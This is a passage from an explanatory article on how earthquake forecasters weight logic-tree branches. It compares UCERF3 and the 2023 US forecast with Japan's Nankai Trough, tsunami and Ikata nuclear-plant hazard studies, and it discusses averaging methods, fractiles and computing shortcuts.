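The last two choices also started with equal weights. The review panel advised giving less weight to fixed smoothing because it probably spreads earthquakes too widely in some areas. It also advised giving less weight to the Reasenberg method because several aftershock sequences were still visible in the earthquake record after the method was applied.

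The 2023 forecast takes its weights for the largest off-fault earthquake directly from UCERF3 and uses them throughout the western states. UCERF3 gave M 7.3 a low weight because of a comparison with California's deformation models.

The weights on the total rate look more like the result of a calculation. The low and high values are about two standard deviations from the preferred one. Three points at those distances have the same spread as the bell curve they represent if their weights are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The forecast's weights are almost identical, at 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13. Unlike UCERF3's lopsided weights, they include no extra allowance for an unusually quiet historical period.

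Field and colleagues say that they left several choices at equal weights because they had no good basis for unequal ones. In principle, they could have given more weight to branches that fitted the data better, but a better fit does not always mean a better model. Branches with a high b-value appear to fit well because they contain many small earthquakes, which the inversion can arrange to match random errors in the slip rates.

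Equal weighting still favors ideas that are represented by more branches. For example, the scaling relations differ on whether large earthquakes rupture deeper than small ones. Two of the five relations in UCERF3 assumed that they do, so deeper rupture had a weight of 0.4. For the 2023 forecast, the developers dropped one of the three shallow relations and added two new shallow ones, the second because the review panel was concerned that slip in long ruptures might be even larger. With four shallow relations and two deep ones, the weight on deeper rupture fell to 0.33, although the developers had added the last relation to widen the range of slip, not to make deep rupture less likely.

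## How Japan chooses scenarios and weights them

Japan's Earthquake Research Committee usually publishes its probabilities without drawing a logic tree. It assesses each inland fault or stretch of offshore trench separately, using either a single set of inputs or a range of values. Modellers apply weights later, when they combine these probabilities into national maps of earthquake shaking. Japanese engineers have also drawn full logic trees, with weights from experts, for tsunamis and for a nuclear power plant.

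### The Committee's yearly routine

For each source of large earthquakes, the Committee estimates the mean interval, the date of the last earthquake and the aperiodicity, α, and uses them in the BPT formula to calculate a probability. If it does not know the date, it uses the Poisson model instead. As the Headquarters explained in its yearly update of 14 January 2026, the probabilities for most inland faults look the same from one year to the next because the mean intervals are several thousand years long and the Committee normally rounds to one significant figure.

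The Committee also gives each source a rank, because the public and local governments might find probabilities alone hard to understand or see them as low. It uses separate scales for trench earthquakes and inland faults.

| Label | Trench earthquakes, 30-year probability | Inland faults, 30-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Rank III: 26% or more | Rank S: 3% or more |
| Somewhat high | Rank II: 3% to 26% | Rank A: 0.1% to 3% |
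| None | Rank I: below 3% | Rank Z: below 0.1% |
| Unknown | Rank X | Rank X |

The 26 percent limit corresponds to an earthquake that happens once a century on average, for which the Poisson model gives a 30-year probability of 1 − exp(−30/100). The 3 percent limit corresponds to one every 1,000 years. A probability of 10 percent ranks as "high" for an inland fault but only "somewhat high" for a trench. An asterisk after the rank means that the time since the source's last earthquake is at least 0.7 of its mean interval.

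When the Committee publishes a range of probabilities, the upper end determines the rank. One of the two probabilities it gave for the Nankai Trough in 2025 was 20 to 50 percent, which is still Rank III (Japan Science and Technology Agency, *Nankai Trough megaquake*, 2025).

### The trench off Nemuro

For the large earthquake it expects off Nemuro, the Committee uses a mean interval of 65.1 years and an α of 0.22. The last such earthquake was in 1973, so by 1 January 2026 about 52.5 years had passed, or 0.81 of the mean interval.

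The closed form for BPT gives F(52.5) = 0.19 and F(82.5) = 0.88. The probability of an earthquake in the next 30 years is then (0.88 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.69 / 0.81, or about 0.85. The Poisson model gives 0.37 for the same mean interval.

The Committee's own figure rose from 84 percent in January 2025 to 85 percent a year later. Rounding to one significant figure turned these into "about 80 percent" and "about 90 percent", which is why Jiji Press reported a ten-point rise.

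The Committee calculates the 85 percent probability off Nemuro without a logic tree, though a Californian working group might have used branches for any of the inputs. For the Tokachi source, next to Nemuro on the same trench, the Committee uses an α of 0.38, which would lower the probability off Nemuro to 68 percent. By using only 0.22 for Nemuro, the Committee in effect gives that value a weight of 1.

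Sometimes the Committee keeps several values of α and publishes a range. For earthquakes of about M 7.4 close to the coast of Miyagi, it uses a single mean interval of 38.0 years but values of α from 0.1 to 0.24, and gives a 30-year probability of 79 to 95 percent. Putting 0.1 and 0.24 into the BPT formula reproduces the two ends of that range, so the whole range comes from not knowing how regular these earthquakes are. Weights on the values of α would have let the Committee publish an average and shown readers whether 79 or 95 percent is more believable.

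Ranges for inland faults are often much wider, because the mean interval and the date of the last earthquake are uncertain too. For the northern section of the Itoigawa–Shizuoka Tectonic Line, a fault system that crosses central Japan, the Committee gives 0.01 to 16 percent. The upper end puts the section in Rank S, although the lower end would put it in Rank Z.

The Committee also must choose which evidence to use. The Kuril Trench off Hokkaido produces rare earthquakes of M 8.8 or more, the last of them in the 17th century. According to the Headquarters' *全国地震動予測地図 2020年版 作成条件・計算結果編* (2021), the technical volume of the 2020 hazard maps, the Committee took the mean interval of 340 to 380 years from surveys in one district, Akkeshi. Surveys elsewhere could have given a different interval, and the published range of 7 to 40 percent does not allow for that.

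### Average and maximum cases

The Committee produces the National Seismic Hazard Maps with the National Research Institute for Earth Science and Disaster Resilience (NIED), which runs the website that publishes the results. The Committee first released the maps in 2005, according to the Headquarters' *Outline of the National Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan (2020)* (2021). The best-known map shows the probability that each place will have shaking of at least "6-Lower" within 30 years. Shaking at this level, the third-highest of ten on Japan's intensity scale, can topple furniture and damage weak houses.

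To calculate a map, the modellers need one probability for each source, not a range. The Headquarters' *National Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan (2020)* (2021) describes two ways to get it. In the "average case", they calculate the probability from the middle of the ranges for a fault's mean interval between earthquakes and the date of its last earthquake. In the "maximum case", they use the highest probability in the Committee's range. For trench earthquakes with a wide range, they base the average case on geological data. The printed maps show only the average case, and the maximum case is on NIED's website.

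The two probabilities can differ widely. The Headquarters' *全国地震動予測地図 2020年版の地震活動モデルの概要*, a summary of the earthquake model behind the 2020 maps, lists 30-year probabilities of 13 and 37 percent for the 17th-century type of earthquake on the Kuril Trench. For earthquakes of about M 8 on the Sagami Trough, south of Tokyo, they are 0.8 and 5.7 percent.

The average case is calculated from average inputs, so it differs from the weighted average of a logic tree, which averages probabilities. Suppose a fault has a mean interval of 2,000 to 4,000 years, last broke 1,000 to 3,000 years ago and has an α of 0.24, the Committee's usual value for inland faults. The table shows the BPT probability for the middle values and for each combination of extremes.

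| Mean interval (years) | Years since last earthquake | 30-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (average case) | 2,000 | 0.8% |
| 2,000 (maximum case) | 3,000 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | almost 0% |

A logic tree with equal weights on the four combinations of extremes would give 2.6 percent, three times the probability in the average case. Using only the extremes exaggerates the spread, but a tree with nine combinations spread evenly over the two ranges still gives about 1.6 percent. The weighted average is higher than the average case because the probability is very high if the fault is long overdue, and the low probabilities on the other branches do not offset it. The average case does not reflect the possibility that the fault is overdue.

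The maximum case has the opposite problem. It may suit someone who wants to be cautious about a single site, but it is unlikely that every fault in Japan is at the top of its range at once. An insurer cannot work out what losses to expect on average from either map.

### 176 ways to break the Nankai Trough

Modellers need more than one earthquake scenario for the Nankai Trough because its past earthquakes broke very different areas, and which places shake hardest depends on the areas that break. In 1707 the Hoei earthquake broke most of the trough at once. In 1854 two earthquakes broke the eastern and western parts about a day apart, and another pair broke them in 1944 and 1946.

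After the 2011 tsunami, the Committee set up a Subcommittee for Tsunami Evaluations, which published a list of possible rupture patterns with a weight for each in 2020. The Headquarters' *Outline of "Probabilistic Hazard Assessment of Tsunami due to Large Earthquakes"* (2020) describes how the subcommittee divided the trough into six segments along its length, labelled Z, A, B, C, D and E from west to east, and into shallow, intermediate and deep parts. The subcommittee then listed the combinations that could break, some in a single earthquake and others in a series. For example, AB|CD means that A and B break in one earthquake and C and D in another.

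The group excluded some combinations, such as earthquakes that rupture only the deep part or all three depths. This left 176 patterns, from M 7.6 to M 9.0. The group also left out the "largest-possible earthquake" that disaster planners consider, because nobody can say how often it happens. That earthquake therefore has a weight of zero on the map, although the Headquarters warns that it cannot be ruled out.

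The group set the weights in three steps:

- Patterns in which no earthquake breaks more than three segments along the trough received 2/3 of the weight, and patterns with an earthquake that breaks four or more received 1/3.
- Within each of these groups, patterns confined to the intermediate depth, as in known earthquakes, received 4/5. Patterns with other depths received 1/5.
- Within each resulting group, combinations of segments with a historical precedent received 4/5, and all others received 1/5.

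The patterns in each final group share its weight equally.

| Segments broken at once | Depth | Combination of segments | Group weight | Patterns | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three | Intermediate only | With precedent | 0.4267 | 2 | 0.2133 |
| Up to three | Intermediate only | Other | 0.1067 | 35 | 0.0030 |
| Up to three | Other | With precedent | 0.1067 | 6 | 0.0178 |
| Up to three | Other | Other | 0.0267 | 92 | 0.0003 |
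| Four or more | Intermediate only | With precedent | 0.2133 | 3 | 0.0711 |
| Four or more | Intermediate only | Other | 0.0533 | 8 | 0.0067 |
| Four or more | Other | With precedent | 0.0533 | 8 | 0.0067 |
| Four or more | Other | Other | 0.0133 | 22 | 0.0006 |

The five patterns with a precedent in both depth and segments together receive 64 percent of the weight. The 114 patterns with no precedent in either share 4 percent.

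The split between 2/3 and 1/3 has a basis in the earthquake record. Great earthquakes have struck the trough every 100 to 200 years and Hoei-class ones every 300 to 600 years, so about one in three is Hoei-class. The 4/5 splits rest on judgement. The Headquarters explains why it prefers patterns with a precedent, but not why it prefers them by exactly four to one. If those splits were even, the five familiar patterns would have 25 percent of the weight instead of 64.

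Dividing the weight between groups first, and then between the patterns in each group, avoids counting one idea twice. Adding ten more unprecedented patterns to a group would reduce the weight of each pattern in that group, but the familiar patterns would keep theirs. The choice of categories still matters, because patterns AB|CD and AB|CDE differ only in whether the easternmost segment also breaks, yet each has a weight of 0.2133.

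These weights also mean something different from most of those in UCERF3. A deformation model is right or wrong for every earthquake, but the Nankai Trough could rupture in different patterns from one earthquake to the next. The 1/3 weight on long ruptures mainly reflects how often they happen, so it describes aleatory variability, as in the coin game where someone draws a new coin before each toss. The 1/5 weights are harder to classify because they cover two possibilities: an unprecedented pattern may happen occasionally, or it may be physically impossible.

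The Nankai model in the 2020 hazard maps is based on these patterns and weights, combined with a 74 percent probability of a great earthquake in the 30 years from January 2020. Long ruptures therefore account for about 25 of the 74 percentage points, and each of the two most heavily weighted patterns for about 16.

The new weights changed the map most noticeably inland of the trough's eastern end. At the city hall in Kofu, west of Tokyo, the probability of shaking of 6-Lower or more within 30 years fell from 50 percent in the 2018 edition to 36 percent. The Headquarters attributes the drop to the new Nankai model, which gives less weight to earthquakes that reach the stretch between Cape Omaezaki and the Fuji River and includes smaller earthquakes of about M 8.0. Further west, from inland Kinki to eastern Kochi, probabilities rose slightly, partly because the model gives more weight to earthquakes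 that involve the deep part.

Other changes to the map were larger and unrelated to earthquakes. The probability at Osaka's city hall fell from 55 to 30 percent because the modellers reclassified the ground from delta to sandbar, and sandbars amplify shaking less.

### Equal weights for want of evidence

The modellers use simpler rules elsewhere. For the very large earthquakes on the Kuril Trench, they weight the possible ruptures by magnitude, following the Gutenberg–Richter distribution with a b-value of 0.9, and share the weight equally between ruptures of the same magnitude. M 8.7 therefore has nearly twice the weight of M 9.0. The modellers assume these relative frequencies because there are far too few such earthquakes to measure them.

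For earthquakes on unidentified faults, the modellers estimate rates from past earthquakes. Before the 2020 edition, they removed aftershocks and used no data from after 2010, to keep out the many aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. But earthquakes around its source were still more frequent than before 2011, and removing aftershocks might now understate the rate. Counting every earthquake gives a rate closer to an upper limit. In the 2020 edition, the modellers used both methods and gave each half the weight because, as the Headquarters says, not enough is known to justify any other split. The developers of the 2023 US forecast gave the same reason for several of their equal weights.

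The modellers also give equal weights to the renewal and Poisson models for the large earthquakes that the Committee has evaluated along the eastern margin of the Japan Sea. This is a logic tree with one choice, like the example fault's. The equal weighting has a large effect off southwestern Hokkaido, where an M 7.8 earthquake struck in 1993. The Committee estimates a mean interval of 500 to 1,400 years between such earthquakes, and its January 2026 list gives a 30-year probability of almost 0 percent. The Poisson model gives 2 to 6 percent for those intervals, so averaging the two gives 1 to 3 percent.

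The same source can therefore have a probability of almost zero and the lowest rank on the Committee's list, yet contribute noticeably to the hazard map. The list alone does not show that the map's modellers give some weight to calculations that ignore the date of the last earthquake.

### Questionnaires about tsunamis

Japanese tsunami researchers were using explicit logic trees well before 2011. The Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which is separate from the Committee's own subcommittee, worked on the method for nuclear power plants. The method was meant to estimate how often a tsunami would exceed any given height at a point on the coast.

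*Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis and its Applications* (Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, 2007) describes a tree with branches for where tsunamis start, how large and frequent the earthquakes are, how the faults slip and how far the calculated heights may be off. For each earthquake, a computer simulation gives a central estimate of the tsunami's height at the coast. Each path through the tree produces a hazard curve, which shows how often a tsunami exceeds each height.

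Annaka and colleagues set the weights for error in the calculated heights by comparing calculations with historical tsunamis. They set the weights for competing hypotheses by sending a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts, who divided the weight between the alternatives. The results include a mean curve and five others that show the spread from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

This separation is sensible, because records of past tsunamis can show how accurate a simulation is but often cannot show where a tsunami could start. Experts disagreed, for example, about whether large "tsunami earthquakes" can occur anywhere along the Japan Trench. These earthquakes break the shallow part of the plate boundary, close to the trench, and raise a much larger tsunami than their shaking would suggest. One off Sanriku, in the north, killed about 22,000 people in 1896. No comparable earthquake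 was on record off Fukushima, so experts had to decide whether that stretch was different or had just gone a few centuries without one.

For a plant on that stretch, the weight on "anywhere" can determine most of the hazard. In a hypothetical case, a tsunami above some height reaches the plant once every 1,000 years on average if such earthquakes can occur anywhere, and never if they cannot. If the experts weight the two hypotheses equally, the weighted average rate is once every 2,000 years. With a weight of 0.2 on "anywhere", it is once every 5,000 years. Neither average matches the rate under either hypothesis, but both account for the possible tsunami, which an engineer might ignore by using only the hypothesis that most experts preferred.

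The electricity industry took a close interest in the method. *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, a conference poster by Annaka, Satake and colleagues, reported a trial calculation for the Pacific coast of northeastern Japan. One of its five authors worked for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and another for a TEPCO engineering company. The team recommended the method for assessing the risk to important coastal buildings and for estimating how likely a tsunami was to exceed the height a plant was designed for. They included only tsunamis caused by earthquakes, not those from undersea landslides or collapsing volcanoes.

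Engineers from the same two companies also applied a logic tree in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. They wrote that a tsunami could exceed the design height because of the uncertainties involved, and treated the tsunami hazard as the first part of a larger calculation that would also cover how structures and safety systems fail. TEPCO's engineers therefore had a way to estimate the probability of such a tsunami before the 2011 tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi.

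The 2020 hazard maps no longer use a vote to decide where tsunami earthquakes can occur. Their modellers treat the trench from off Aomori to off Boso, east of Tokyo, as one zone in which such earthquakes can occur, with a probability of 25 percent in 30 years. This is close to giving the questionnaire's "anywhere" option a weight of 1.

### The Ikata study

Japan's most elaborate logic tree was made for the Ikata nuclear power plant on the island of Shikoku, near a long, active fault zone called the Median Tectonic Line. In 2015, the plant's operator, Shikoku Electric Power, began a project to improve its risk assessment, which included commissioning Japan's first SSHAC Level 3 study. In a study of this kind, a team of evaluators debates the evidence with outside specialists in workshops.

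The Nuclear Civil Engineering Committee (2021) of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers summarised the study in its report on a lecture by Shinichi Matsuzaki, a manager at Shikoku Electric. A team of seven experts evaluated the earthquake sources, and another seven evaluated how the ground would shake. A separate five-member review panel checked that the work was technically sound and followed the SSHAC procedure. Including the specialists who supplied data or argued for particular models, more than 50 people from Japan and abroad took part.

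The Ikata project began in 2016 and ended with a final report in October 2020. It included three open workshops, five working meetings for each team and dozens of informal sessions. Kevin Coppersmith, an American consultant who advised the project, insisted that every member attend the meetings, which made them hard to schedule. Sakai, Coppersmith and colleagues from Shikoku Electric, NIED and several universities described the project in *Implementation of SSHAC Level 3 PSHA Project for the Ikata NPP, Japan* (2022).

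The teams considered six earthquake sources, some in the subducting Philippine Sea plate and others in the crust above it. The new tree has between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ branches, compared with about 10⁴ in earlier hazard studies of the plant. Six sources with 15,000 branches each would give about 10²⁵ combinations if any branch for one source could be combined with any branch for the others. The hazard from each source can be calculated separately and then added up, so an analyst does not have to calculate every combination.

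Shikoku Electric had set the level of shaking that the plant must withstand deterministically, by choosing severe earthquakes and calculating their effects without considering how often they happen. The study left that level unchanged and found that shaking exceeds it about once every 10,000 to 100,000 years. Matsuzaki argued that this is reasonable by the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the separate review panel makes it more credible than a calculation by the company alone.

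The estimated hazard rose slightly for very fast and very slow vibrations. Matsuzaki traced this to the teams' decision to include a wide range of models, including ground-shaking formulas poorly suited to hard rock like Ikata's. As a result, a few very unlikely branches with extremely strong shaking noticeably affected the estimate. The 2023 US forecast had the same problem with the Evans model's slip rates and reduced that model's weight. The Ikata teams kept the extreme branches, and Matsuzaki listed their influence and the size of the tree as problems for later studies.

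## Combining the branches into one forecast

Once every branch has a weight, combining the branches takes only multiplication and addition. As in the earlier examples, the forecaster multiplies the weights along each path and uses the products to average the forecasts at the tips:

P̄ = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ, with wᵢ = wᵢ₁ × wᵢ₂ × … × wᵢₙ

Here P̄ is the mean forecast, Pᵢ is the probability at the end of path i, and wᵢ₁ to wᵢₙ are the weights of the alternatives that path i takes at each of the n choices. Because the weights at each choice sum to 1, the path weights also sum to 1.

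Path weights differ far more than branch weights. Suppose one UCERF3 path takes the highest-weighted alternative for the deformation model, the total earthquake rate, the largest off-fault earthquake and the probability model, while another takes the lowest-weighted alternative for each. The weights of these four choices multiply to 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0576 for the first path and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 for the second. If the paths agree on everything else, the first path's weight is 576 times the second's.

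Some choices arise only on certain branches. In an example from the OpenQuake manual, two base models have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first has three possible additions, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second has two, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the weights along each of the five paths gives 0.36, 0.12, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.16, which sum to 1.

### Averaging probabilities or rates

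A forecaster can average the probabilities at the tips of the branches, or average the earthquake rates and calculate one probability from the mean rate, but the two methods give different results. Suppose a fault follows the Poisson model and its yearly earthquake rate is either 0.005 (weight 0.6) or 0.010 (weight 0.4).

| | Probability over 30 years | Probability over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.005 | 0.139 | 0.632 |
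| Rate of 0.010 | 0.259 | 0.865 |
| Weighted average of the two probabilities | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Probability from the mean rate, 0.007 | 0.189 | 0.753 |

Calculating the probability from the mean rate gives a higher result than averaging the branches' probabilities. This is because a probability cannot exceed 1, so doubling the rate less than doubles the probability. The difference is negligible over 30 years but grows with the length of the forecast.

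Averaging the branches' probabilities gives the correct chance of at least one earthquake, which is 0.725 over 200 years. The mean rate of 0.007 per year gives the expected number of earthquakes over that period, which is 0.007 × 200 = 1.4. An insurer estimating its average yearly losses therefore needs the mean rate.

Calculating the chance of at least one earthquake from the mean rate gives the wrong answer because it ignores how a quiet period should change the weights. After 100 years without an earthquake, the weight on the lower rate should rise from 0.6 to 0.71, which lowers the mean rate for the second century from 0.007 to 0.0064.

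Studies of nuclear sites usually average rates. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, defines the mean hazard as the weighted average of the yearly frequencies at each level of shaking. At the frequencies that matter for nuclear plants, such as once in 10,000 years, averaging rates gives nearly the same result as averaging probabilities, because a yearly rate that low is almost equal to the yearly probability.

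For a region with several faults, the forecaster also has to finish the regional calculation at each tip before averaging. Suppose ten faults share the uncertain rate, so all have a rate of 0.005 or all have a rate of 0.010. The chance that at least one breaks within 30 years is 0.777 or 0.950, and the weighted average is 0.846. Averaging each fault's probability first and then treating the faults as independent gives 0.874, which is too high.

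Engineers face a similar choice when they design for shaking that occurs once in 1,000 years. Suppose two equally weighted models put this shaking at 0.2 g and 0.6 g. Averaging the shaking gives 0.40 g. If shaking twice as strong is four times rarer in both models, their yearly rates for 0.45 g are 0.0002 and 0.0018. Those rates average 0.001, or once in 1,000 years, so an engineer who averages the rates would design for 0.45 g. Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that averaging the shaking may be more rational, because engineers choose a return period first and then find how strong the shaking will be.

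### The mean or the fractiles

A forecaster can publish fractiles as well as the mean. To find a fractile, the forecaster sorts the branch results from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches a stated share, such as 50 percent for the median. The fractile is the result at which that happens. In the small tree, the lower 30-year probability has 60 percent of the weight, so the median is 0.139, well below the mean of 0.187. The 84th percentile is 0.259.

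The argument for using the mean treats the weights as probabilities, as Musson does. The weighted average is then the probability of an earthquake, and there is nothing left for a fractile to measure. The distinction between randomness and lack of knowledge may also be less fundamental than it seems. In reviewing the SSHAC guidelines, the National Academies pointed to a passage that cites leading philosophers for the view that "there is only one kind of uncertainty", which comes from lack of knowledge. A homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance has no reason to treat randomness and lack of knowledge differently.

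The mean also leads to better decisions when the aim is to keep expected costs low. Suppose strengthening a building costs $160,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage if the earthquake struck within 30 years. With the mean of 0.187, the expected saving is $187,000, so the work is worthwhile. An owner who used the median would expect to save only $139,000 and would leave the building as it was. The median doesn't depend on how far above it the higher results are, so it would be the same if the upper branch gave 0.9.

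Supporters of fractiles reply that the mean hides disagreement. Marzocchi and colleagues point out that two sites can have the same mean hazard but very different spreads, and that a later study is more likely to change the mean at the site with the wider spread. A few extreme branches can also dominate the mean, as the Evans model did on the King Range fault.

ONR expects the mean and at least the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles, for shaking as rare as once in 10 million years. This is partly because later safety calculations for the plant need the whole distribution. The building's owner needs the spread, not just the mean, to work out whether more research is worth paying for. If the owner could learn the fault's true rate before deciding, the expected gain would be about $12,000, because the work is not worth its cost at the lower rate.

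However, fractiles show only the uncertainty that the branches cover. In *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues describe the spread as the uncertainty "captured in the results". A team that considers only a few similar models will get a narrow spread, even if the site is poorly understood. UCERF3 may have this problem. According to *Analysis of mean seismic ground motion and its uncertainty* (2018), its alternative slip rates commonly cluster around their mean and do not reflect the broader range of possible rates.

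Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared the spreads of results in thirty studies of individual sites, half of which followed the SSHAC guidelines. Their measures included the ratio of the mean to the median and the logarithm of the ratio of the 84th to the 16th percentile. In the small tree, the mean is 1.34 times the median because the higher branch raises the mean.

### Minimum and maximum values in UCERF3

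For each of California's main faults, Field and colleagues publish the mean across the 5,760 branches, along with the lowest and highest values. The table gives the probability of an earthquake of M 6.7 or more in the 30 years starting in 2007 for UCERF2 and 2014 for UCERF3, with the range in brackets.

| Fault | UCERF2 | UCERF3 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern San Andreas | 0.60 (0.23–0.94) | 0.53 (0.17–0.93) |
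| Northern San Andreas | 0.21 (0.06–0.40) | 0.33 (0.01–0.73) |
| Hayward–Rodgers Creek | 0.32 (0.12–0.68) | 0.32 (0.14–0.54) |
| Calaveras | 0.08 (0.02–0.22) | 0.25 (0.10–0.54) |
| San Jacinto | 0.32 (0.14–0.55) | 0.09 (0.00–0.35) |
| Garlock | 0.06 (0.03–0.13) | 0.08 (0.00–0.37) |
| Elsinore | 0.11 (0.05–0.25) | 0.05 (0.01–0.17) |

UCERF3's mean forecasts for the northern San Andreas and Hayward–Rodgers Creek faults are almost equal, but the forecasts vary much more between branches for the northern San Andreas.

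Field and colleagues considered publishing 95 percent confidence bounds but decided that these "would be misleading". Such bounds imply a 95 percent chance that the right answer lies inside them. That requires the tree to include every viable model, and the researchers know that it does not.

On the Calaveras and San Jacinto faults, the UCERF3 mean is outside the entire UCERF2 range, so it would also be outside any narrower 95 percent bounds. Field and colleagues attribute the changes mostly to new slip rates, weaker segmentation and ruptures that involve several faults. UCERF2's branches largely omitted these possibilities.

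The minimum and maximum have the same weakness, and Field and colleagues warn that these values apply only within an "inevitably limited model". They also don't reflect the weights. A path that takes the least favoured alternative at each of the four choices described earlier has less than one hundred-thousandth of the total weight, but it could still set the minimum or maximum. Percentiles with a clear warning about missing models would be more informative, because they show where most of the weight is.

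The mean and range of the branches don't show how much a forecast depends on whether the time since the last earthquake matters. For the Kickapoo fault, which broke in 1992, the branches give probabilities from about 1 in 90 million to 1 in 60, with a mean of 0.0009. The Poisson branches, which ignore the time since the last earthquake, average 0.004 and have a weight of 0.2, so they contribute 0.0008, or nearly nine tenths of the mean. The renewal branches, which take that time into account, average only about 0.0001.

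### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues propose an alternative called ensemble modelling. They treat the branches as a sample of reasonable models and use it to estimate an underlying distribution, which describes where the true value is likely to be. The models can come from a logic tree or from separate research groups, but they must be an unbiased sample, and their weights must account for overlap between them.

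For probabilities, they usually fit a Beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. The analyst calculates the weighted mean m and variance v of the branch results and sets the curve's two parameters, a and b, to match:

a = mk and b = (1 − m)k, where k = m(1 − m)/v − 1

For the small tree's 30-year probabilities, m is 0.187 and v is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.259 − 0.139)², or about 0.0035. These values make a about 8 and b about 35.

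| | Two branches | Fitted Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Median | 0.139 | 0.18 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.139 to 0.259 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Weight between 0.15 and 0.25 | None | More than half |

The mean stays the same by design, but the distribution now covers the gap between the two branches, and about a third of it lies outside the range between their original values. This makes sense if 0.005 and 0.010 are convenient points in a continuous range of possible rates, but less sense if they come from two incompatible ideas about, for example, whether the fault always breaks with its neighbour, because the values in between might then match neither idea.

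Marzocchi and colleagues met this problem when they applied the method to 7,200 results from a UCERF3 logic tree. The Beta distribution fitted the results for Los Angeles very well, but it fitted poorly for Redding, in northern California, where the results formed two clusters. They suggest keeping both clusters if the models are a representative sample, or filling the gap if the models happen to cover only two extremes. They admit that this choice is subjective but consider it less subjective than reporting the mean alone. That is debatable, since the branch results don't show which option is right.

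The method is most useful for small trees. Marzocchi and colleagues also built a tree with 15 branches for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna. They calculate that the true value has about a 13 percent chance of falling outside the range of 15 results. With thousands of branches, the fitted curve adds little. If the branches share a bias, the curve will have it too.

Vazquez and Jordan (2023), in *Bayesian Assimilation of Deterministic Multicycle Earthquake Simulations into Probabilistic Rupture Forecasts*, also replaced branches with smooth curves. They used the full UCERF3 tree to give each rupture's rate a Gamma distribution, which covers all positive values, and then updated these distributions with rates from a computer simulation of fault physics. The Gamma form let them calculate the update with a simple formula. But they treated the rates as independent, which loses some of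 the information in each branch, because ruptures on the same fault share a fixed amount of slip.

### Computing shortcuts

Calculating the shaking at thousands of sites for every branch takes a lot of computing. One shortcut is to average the earthquake models first and calculate the shaking once. WGCEP's *UCERF3 Fault System Solutions*, a guide for users of the forecast, describes a "branch averaged solution" for each of the two fault models. In each solution, a rupture's rate and magnitude are the weighted means of its values on 720 branches.

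Averaging the rates introduces no error, because the mean frequency of shaking is proportional to them, but averaging the magnitudes does. If a rupture is M 7.0 on one branch and M 7.4 on another, the frequency of strong shaking averaged over the two branches generally differs from the frequency for M 7.2. According to WGCEP, the resulting hazard curves differ from the true mean by up to 7 percent.

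Averaging the branches introduces less error when more of the choices are kept separate. USGS's *UCERF3.3 Branch Averaged Solutions* maps this error for three averaged versions, using the peak ground acceleration that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

| Averaged solutions | Choices kept separate | Error marked on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fault model | About 20 percent |
| 8 | Fault and deformation models | About 10 percent |
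| 40 | Fault and deformation models, scaling relation | About 2 percent |

The text beside the maps is more favourable. It gives the error of the 8-solution version as within 1 percent except at a few locations, where the 10 percent figure probably applies, and describes the 40-solution version as an exact match. The 40 solutions presumably work so well because the remaining choices change how often ruptures happen but not their magnitudes.

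WGCEP also offers a "true mean" solution, which keeps a separate copy of a rupture for each magnitude. It reproduces the mean but does not work with renewal models, because it can also duplicate the subsections. If a subsection that breaks every 150 years is split into two copies with half the rate each, each copy appears to break every 300 years. A century after an earthquake, the renewal model would then place the fault a third of the way through its cycle instead of two thirds.

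Monte Carlo sampling, in which the computer draws paths at random in proportion to their weights and averages the results, is more flexible. In the small tree, the typical error in the mean is 0.006 with 100 draws and 0.0006 with 10,000. Marzocchi and colleagues recommend sampling for loss estimates, where combining every hazard branch with every model of building damage could take too long. But sampling easily misses unlikely branches. A path with a weight of 0.0001 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws, so a small sample is a poor guide to the minimum and maximum.

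Exact fractiles are much harder to compute than means. To compute a mean, a computer can add each result to a running total and discard it, but to find a fractile it normally has to keep all the results for sorting. New Zealand's 2022 hazard model has 979,776 paths. OpenQuake's *Release notes v3.20* report that a single machine can now calculate the model's mean but still runs out of memory when computing the fractiles.

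## Why Japan published two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

On 26 September 2025, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee published two probabilities of an earthquake of about M 8 to 9 in the Nankai Trough in the next 30 years. A model that uses the size of the last earthquake gave "60 to 90 percent or higher", and the ordinary BPT model gave 20 to 50 percent. The Committee had only these two forecasts to combine, but it chose to keep them separate and gave neither weights nor an average. According to JST, the Committee had never before listed two probabilities for a single earthquake.

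### Forecasting from the size of the last earthquake

The higher probability comes from the time-predictable model, which Kunihiko Shimazaki and Takashi Nakata published in 1980. In this model, strain builds up at a steady rate and the fault always breaks at the same level of strain, but some earthquakes release more strain than others. After a larger release, the plates take longer to bring the fault back to its breaking point. The size of the last earthquake therefore determines the wait for the next one, but not how large the next one will be.

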